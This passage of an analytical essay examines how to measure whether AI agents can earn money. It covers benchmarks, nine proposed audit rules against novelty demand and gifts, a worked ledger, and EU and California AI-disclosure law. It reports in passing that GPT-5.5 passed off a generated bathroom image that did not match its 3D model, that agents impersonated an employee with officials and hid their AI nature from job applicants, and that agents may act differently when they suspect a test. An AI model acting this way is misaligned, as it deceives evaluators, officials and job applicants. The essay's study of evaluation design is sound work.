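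The judges don't pay for the work, so they can't inflate its revenue out of curiosity. They may still be biased if they know an AI made it. The Center for AI Safety calls the professional's version the gold standard and doesn't mention hiding from the judges which version is the AI's. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from many occupations, expert graders compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing who made each one.

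Blinding works only if graders can't recognize AI work, and it isn't clear how often they can. Some work in the RLI contained clues. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model, and Fable 5's ring had carelessly rounded prongs. But the buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment couldn't tell which computer games an AI had designed.

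Recognizing the AI's ring doesn't always bias a grader. If a grader identifies the ring by its poor prongs and marks it down for them, the low mark is fair. To measure bias, researchers would have to show the same ring to two groups of graders and tell only one group that an AI made it.

Replacing the human graders with an AI would remove their curiosity and prejudice, but it currently makes the scores less accurate. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded at 17.9% of the projects, while human graders put the figure at 6.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but often failed to inspect files properly, so it could miss tricks like GPT-5.5's with the bathroom. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval also agreed with human experts less often than the experts agreed with each other.

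Claude Opus 5 has an Elo rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, a separate leaderboard based on OpenAI's benchmark, which puts it more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The leaderboard compares the quality of the models' work but doesn't measure whether a client would pay for it.

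Both benchmarks also give the agent a clear task. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores would not mean AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The RLI excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, so an agent never has to work out what a vague client wants or persuade anyone to hire it.

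### Who finds the customers?

All of these tests avoid curious buyers by using built-in demand. The simulation generates the vending machine's customers, an exchange already has people willing to trade, and the benchmarks provide the agent's projects.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Alpha Arena | RLI and GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can curious buyers raise the score? | No | Only by copying trades | No, but graders may recognize AI work |
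| Can related parties raise it by buying? | No | Unlikely in a large market | No |
| Can speculation on the AI's fame raise it? | No | Yes, in a small market | No |
| Must the agent find customers? | No | No | No |
| Must it do marketing? | No | No | Only as a set task |
| Must it deal with suppliers? | Simulated ones | No | No |
| Must it manage physical work? | Simulated stocking only | No | No |

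The best models also differ from test to test. Fable 5.2 has almost twice GPT-6 Astra's reported score on the RLI, yet it ranked 12th in Vending-Bench 2, which Astra led in September. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 42% of its trading money in late 2025, around the time it was helping Anthropic's office machines reach mostly profitable weeks. Fable 5.2's suspicion may explain some of its poor rank, and luck may explain some of Sonnet's loss. But designing a ring, negotiating with a wholesaler and trading bitcoin are different skills, so a high score in one is weak evidence of ability in the others.

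A claim about a public venture therefore needs a test of the specific skill involved. If someone credits an AI-run shop's profit to clever buying and pricing, a good result in Vending-Bench 2 makes that more believable. If the same system with the same tools repeatedly loses money there, it becomes more likely that the shop's profit came from curious customers or human helpers, unless the agent is behaving differently because it suspects a test. None of the three approaches can test whether an agent is good at winning customers, which is where the AI label can help most.

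## What rules would keep curiosity out of a $100,000 to $1 million test?

Only a test in an open market can show whether an agent can find its own customers, and such a test needs rules about which money counts. The nine rules proposed below are based on how AI ventures have made money so far. They are designed to test the claim that an agent could reach $1 million as an ordinary seller. Someone who thinks an agent deserves credit for winning attention could drop several of them. The time limits and percentages are starting points, not measured values.

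### Money that does not count

> Rule 1. Gifts, grants, prizes, loans and investments are not revenue.

Without this rule, an agent could pass because a rich admirer sent it money, as Marc Andreessen did with Truth Terminal. The drawback is that an AI fundraiser can't take part and needs its own test. The easiest way around the rule is to disguise a gift as a purchase. If an admirer pays $500 for a mug that everyone else can buy for $28, only $28 should count as revenue, because the other $472 is a gift. A sponsor can also lower the venture's costs, for example by providing free premises or free use of an AI model. The auditor should count the market price of these as an expense.

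> Rule 2 excludes money from any token issued by the agent, its developer or its fans, including trading fees. Other assets count only once the venture has sold them for cash.

This rule would have excluded the fan-made token that made up most of Lobstar Wilde's paper fortune, along with the token's trading fees. It could be unfair to a software company that sells prepaid credits as tokens, so credits should count when a customer redeems them for a service. An agent might evade the rule by selling numbered membership cards that fans trade, so the auditor should treat any product as a token if most of its buyers want it for resale. Candles left unsold at the end of the test should count for no more than the venture paid for them.

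> Rule 3. Sales to related parties do not count towards the target, and the venture reports them separately.

Under the international accounting standard IAS 24, a business's related parties include people who control it or have significant influence over it, its senior managers, close relatives of these people, and companies in the same group. This definition is too narrow for an earning test because it would leave out most of the Anthropic employees who bought from the office vending machine. The test's definition should also include all staff, investors and business partners of the developer and of the company that made the model.

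It should also add anyone who has bet on the result. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes how people who bet on asset prices in prediction markets can trade the asset that decides their bet. Bettors on an earning test could similarly influence the result by buying from the agent. Someone who will win $300,000 if the agent passes could spend $200,000 on its candles and still be $100,000 ahead.

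The rule excludes some ordinary demand, especially in a city like San Francisco, where many of a shop's neighbours work in AI. Reporting these sales separately at least lets readers judge them. An insider can evade the rule by asking a friend to buy, and probably only checks on the buyers would reveal this.

> **Rule 4.** Sponsorship does not count if the sponsor bought it to be associated with the AI. Other sponsorship counts up to the usual price of reaching the same audience.

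Suppose an agent runs a newsletter whose readers an advertiser could normally reach for $2,000. A software company pays $15,000 to appear in "the first newsletter run by an AI". At most $2,000 should count toward the test, and less if many of the readers subscribed only because of the AI. This rule also excludes extra money an agent earns by bargaining well, because the auditor can't easily tell bargaining skill from the appeal of the AI. A sponsor could avoid the rule by ordering 500 mugs instead of an advertisement, so the auditor should ask large buyers what they did with the goods.

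### Publicity

> Rule 5. Until the test ends, the developer, its investors and the model's maker must not publicize the venture. The agent may advertise its products but not the fact that it is an AI.

This rule stops a famous company from sending its admirers to the shop. It may also remove the developer's main reason for paying for the experiment, since publicity can be worth more than the shop's profits. A research grant to the developer could replace that incentive, if none of the money reached the agent. The rule can't forbid legally required notices, but a plain line at the foot of an email doesn't invite tourists in the way a sign can. A developer could secretly break the rule by tipping off a journalist, so the test should end as a failure if the auditor can trace a leak to the developer.

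> Rule 6. Sales do not count for 60 days after any news report or widely shared post about the venture's AI, or until first-time purchases have stopped falling, whichever is later.

Andon Market was on the front page of the New York Times in its first month, so its early sales would not have counted. The 60-day period is a guess, because novelty fades at such different speeds. The auditor should exclude the rent and wages for those weeks as well as the sales, and extend the deadline to match. An agent could exploit this by buying a year's advertising during the excluded weeks, so the auditor should charge such costs to the months that benefit from them.

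A rival could sabotage the test by calling a reporter every two months, so that no sales ever count. After a year of such pauses in counting, the judges should declare the result undecided. An agent that was famous before the test could also bring its followers along. Starting a new venture under a new name would prevent this.

### Checking the buyers and the books

> Rule 7. At least half of eligible revenue comes from repeat purchases or from buyers whom the auditor has confirmed as unaffiliated.

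This rule guards against a venture that depends on one-time visits from the developer's undeclared friends. The auditor only needs to question a random sample of buyers. If none of 200 has a tie to the developer, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all buyers do. Customers give up some privacy when they answer, and those who refuse may be the ones with ties to the developer.

Allowing either kind of evidence is fairer to shops that sell wedding presents or furniture, which few people buy twice in a year. An agent could inflate its repeat purchases by splitting one order into three or by paying customers to return, so only full-price purchases at least 30 days apart should count as repeats.

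> Rule 8. An independent auditor sees the full ledger, the bank records, the agent's logs and the list of related parties.

The rule prevents a venture from leaving out costs, as Andon Market's reported balance almost certainly did. It also makes circular payments harder. If a developer lent a friend $50,000 to spend in the shop, the shop's and the developer's bank records could help expose it. The sponsor should pay for the audit separately from the $100,000, because an ordinary shop of this size wouldn't need one. The sponsor could still choose a lenient auditor, so the agreement should make the fee independent of the result and let outside researchers check the auditor's work.

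> Rule 9. The developer fixes all terms before the first sale and registers every attempt.

If a company secretly runs 20 ventures, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the company could publish that one as proof of skill. It could also decide after the test which sales to count as novelty demand. Economists avoid similar problems by registering their plans. For example, Rasooly and Rozzi registered an experiment on manipulating prediction markets and stated in advance which kinds of market they would exclude. A developer who wants to avoid publicity can deposit the plan with the auditor, though a dishonest one could still run unregistered attempts through other companies.

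Fixed terms can produce an absurd result when something unexpected happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* defines the gamblers' term "rulescuck" as someone who predicts events well but loses the bet on a technicality. An earning test can reduce this risk by naming people to settle unforeseen cases. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027* has a panel of three judges, agreed in advance, because the question's author has a $1,000 bet on the answer.

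### A worked ledger

A hypothetical venture takes in $1,000,000 during its test. The auditor can read most of the categories from the records, but must estimate the novelty share of sales to the public from surveys and comparisons with other shops.

| Source | Receipts | Eligible revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $350,000 | $0 |
| Gifts | $50,000 | $0 |
| Related parties | $100,000 | $0 |
| Public, novelty demand (40%) | $200,000 | $0 |
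| Public, ordinary demand (60%) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |

The developer could truthfully announce $1 million in revenue, but an ordinary seller would have taken in at most $300,000. That $300,000 is also revenue, not profit. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes Mustafa Suleyman's target as a $1 million profit. Under his later wording, a profit of $900,000 is enough, because the starting $100,000 counts towards the million.

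Suppose the goods cost the venture 40 cents per dollar of sales, the tokens and gifts cost it nothing, and rent, wages and the AI model cost $150,000. The profit across the whole ledger is then $1,000,000 − $240,000 − $150,000 = $610,000.

To find the eligible profit, the auditor should subtract what an ordinary seller would have spent to make the eligible sales. The cost of goods is proportional to sales, so it comes to $120,000 on $300,000 of eligible revenue. Shared costs such as rent would be the same without the curious customers, so the auditor should subtract all $150,000 of them. That leaves a profit of $30,000. If the auditor had subtracted only 30% of the shared costs, to match the 30% of receipts that are eligible, the profit would have appeared to be $135,000.

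Some shared costs do depend on curious customers. If the venture hired an extra assistant for $20,000 only because these customers were crowding the shop, an ordinary seller would have avoided that cost, and the eligible profit would be $50,000. A developer has an incentive to attribute as many costs as possible to curious customers, so the auditor should accept only the attributions that records made at the time support.

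### Reporting the uncertainty

The 40% needs a range. If it comes from a random sample of 400 equal-sized sales, sampling error alone gives a range of about 35% to 45%, and eligible revenue of $275,000 to $325,000. A larger error may come from customers who misjudge what they would have bought elsewhere. Suppose that, after comparing several methods, the auditor considers anything from 25% to 60% plausible:

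| Novelty share of public sales | Eligible revenue | Eligible profit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $375,000 | $75,000 |
| 40% | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| 60% | $200,000 | −$30,000 |

The venture breaks even at a novelty share of 50%. Readers who saw only the central figure of $30,000 wouldn't know that the same shop might lose money as an ordinary seller. The novelty share must also be measured in sales rather than customers. If 40% of customers are curious visitors who mostly buy postcards, their share of sales will be much smaller.

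The agent should pass if it reaches the target even at the highest plausible novelty share, and fail if it misses the target even at the lowest. Otherwise the result is undecided. This venture fails because its eligible profit would be only $150,000 even if none of the public sales were novelty demand.

In a closer case, the result would depend on the estimated novelty share. With $2.5 million in public sales and the same costs, the eligible profit would be $975,000 at a novelty share of 25%, enough to pass under Suleyman's later wording. At 60%, it would be $450,000, too little to pass. The developer would then need a better estimate of the share and could not simply assume a low one.

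### What must a seller disclose?

A developer could avoid much of this estimation by not telling customers about the AI. In the European Union, whether the developer may do this depends on whether the AI deals with customers directly. The European Commission's *Article 50*, an online copy of that part of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The requirement doesn't apply where this is already obvious, or to some law enforcement systems. It took effect on 2 August 2026.

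The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the article applies to agents, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. An agent that manages correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents by the start of the interaction. A mention in the terms and conditions isn't enough. The exception for obvious cases applies only when there is almost no doubt that the person is dealing with an AI.

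Article 50 doesn't appear to require a notice for customers who never interact with the AI, such as those at a café where an AI chooses the menu and prices but a barista takes every order. It does require one for the barista if the AI sends her instructions, unless she already knows she is dealing with an AI, and for a supplier the AI emails. An agent that impersonated an employee in direct contact with officials, as Mona did over Andon Café's alcohol licence, would now probably put its provider in breach.

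A developer could also hide the AI from suppliers by having a person handle all its messages. The Commission accepts this only if that person properly reviews and sends the messages and is really the one dealing with the supplier. Merely having someone available to check them doesn't remove the duty to disclose the AI, so the more an agent does for itself, the more people are entitled to know that it is an AI. The venture would also have to pay the person, who might correct the agent's mistakes.

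The AI Act also excludes systems that serve only scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, where telling them which is which would ruin the experiment. A shop that keeps its customers' money and tries to make a million dollars has another purpose, so it would be risky for a developer to rely on this exclusion. The separate exclusion for testing before a product launch doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for a small company, whichever is lower).

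California's law is narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clear disclosure removes liability. *Section 17940* of the same code defines a bot as an automated online account where all or nearly all the actions are not a person's.

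A San Francisco shop with human assistants and an AI in the back office would therefore probably not have to tell its customers about the AI under this law. An AI that sells online under a human name might also fall outside the law if everything it says about the product is true. Its case would be much weaker if it invented a founder who pours every candle by hand.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have tightened the state's rules by amending both sections, but a committee held it back in August 2025. The state's newer law on companion chatbots excludes bots used only for customer service or business purposes, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. General consumer law still applies in both places, so a seller that falsely advertises a "family-run" shop could violate it even if no AI speaks to a customer.

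### Is it fair to hide the manager?

There is a strong case for telling staff that their manager is an AI. It may decide their hours, judge their work and recommend that the company dismiss them. They need to know this before they accept the job, and they need a person to appeal to when the AI makes a mistake. When Luna hid from some of Andon Market's applicants that it was an AI, it harmed those who would have withdrawn if they had known.

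The case for telling customers that an AI manages the shop is weaker when a person serves them and the goods are what they seem. Shoppers rarely know who chooses a shop's stock or sets its prices, and few would feel wronged if a candle's price came from a spreadsheet. Still, some people object to AI replacing human managers and would rather spend their money elsewhere. Concealing the AI takes that choice away from them and makes them subjects of an experiment they haven't agreed to join.

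The European Commission justifies its disclosure rules partly by saying that people need to know how far to trust what an AI tells them. This matters little to someone buying a candle, but a customer with a nut allergy would want to know that an AI had compiled the list of ingredients. A sensible rule would be to hide the AI manager only when purchases are small and safe, only during the test, and never from someone who asks.

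### Designs that stay honest

An experimenter can put the same notice in every shop, whether a person or an AI manages it: "This shop is part of a study. Its manager may be an AI." The notice is true in every shop and holds the label fixed, so the difference in profit between the AI-run and human-run shops measures the operator effect. This design doesn't measure Y(AI, ordinary), the profit an AI-run shop would make without an AI label, because the notice may attract some curious people and repel others.

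The experimenter can reduce that problem by running 20 shops, of which only two have AI managers, and saying so on the notice. A tourist then has a one in ten chance of visiting an AI-run shop, which gives them little reason to cross the city. People must serve the customers in all 20 shops, because under EU law a notice that the manager *may* be an AI would not be enough for customers who talk to the AI directly. With only two AI-run shops, however, one bad location could distort the result.

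Another option, where the law doesn't require earlier notice, is to tell customers after the test ends. The shop emails them, explains who was in charge and offers a refund. If 30 of 1,000 customers each reclaim $20, the auditor subtracts $600 from eligible revenue and learns that at least 3% of buyers minded enough to act. The shop should wait until the end because customers who found out earlier would tell others. The disadvantage is that a refund doesn't undo a customer's support for an experiment they object to.

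An experimenter could also ask for consent in advance. A supermarket might invite members of its loyalty scheme to join studies whose details they will learn later, then let an AI choose the stock in some branches. The members would have agreed to some secrecy, and they would be shopping for groceries rather than looking for an AI. But the supermarket already has these customers, so the test would show how well the agent serves shoppers, not whether the agent can attract them.

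### Terms that already exist

People have written rules for similar tests on prediction sites, mostly to stop an agent from passing by luck or with hidden human help. Manifold's question on Suleyman's challenge accepts a credible media article, a research paper or a company blog post as evidence, so a developer's own announcement could settle it without anyone having to show a ledger. Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) asks whether an AI will meet the same challenge before 2030, and 57 forecasters put the chance at 16.3%.

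The terms of Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* are stricter in some ways. The agent starts with at most $100. It can't earn the money by trading, gambling or theft, or through any activity where someone could deploy many agents and wait for one to get lucky. It can use a pseudonym if someone confirms it is an AI, so it can sell without advertising that it is one. But the terms require only a voluntary transaction with another party, so a $10,000 gift from an admirer might qualify.

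A third question, *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*, comes from Terminator2, an AI agent that bets on Manifold. It requires a return above 10% and a publicly verifiable record. When a commenter suggested that another bot, Dagonet, had already succeeded, Terminator2 replied that Dagonet's balance included loans and bonuses as well as trading profits. The proposed rule on gifts makes the same distinction. But Terminator2 both decides the answer and has bet on "yes", a conflict of interest that an independent judge would avoid.

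| Proposed rule | $1 million question | $10,000 question | Terminator2's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes gifts | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for loans and bonuses |
| Excludes tokens | Not stated | Trading only | Not stated |
| Separates related parties | No | No | No |
| Limits sponsorship | No | No | Not relevant |
| Limits publicity | No | No | No |
| Excludes sales after press coverage | No | No | Not relevant |
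| Checks who the buyers are | No | No | Not relevant |
| Requires an independent audit | No | No | No, but the record must be public |
| Requires developers to register every attempt | No | No | No |

Question writers could close several of these gaps with one sentence that excludes gifts, tokens, paper values and sales to related parties. They have no access to the customers, so they can't measure novelty demand themselves. But they could require the developer to publish an audited breakdown of its revenue, and resolve the question as "no" if none appears by the deadline.
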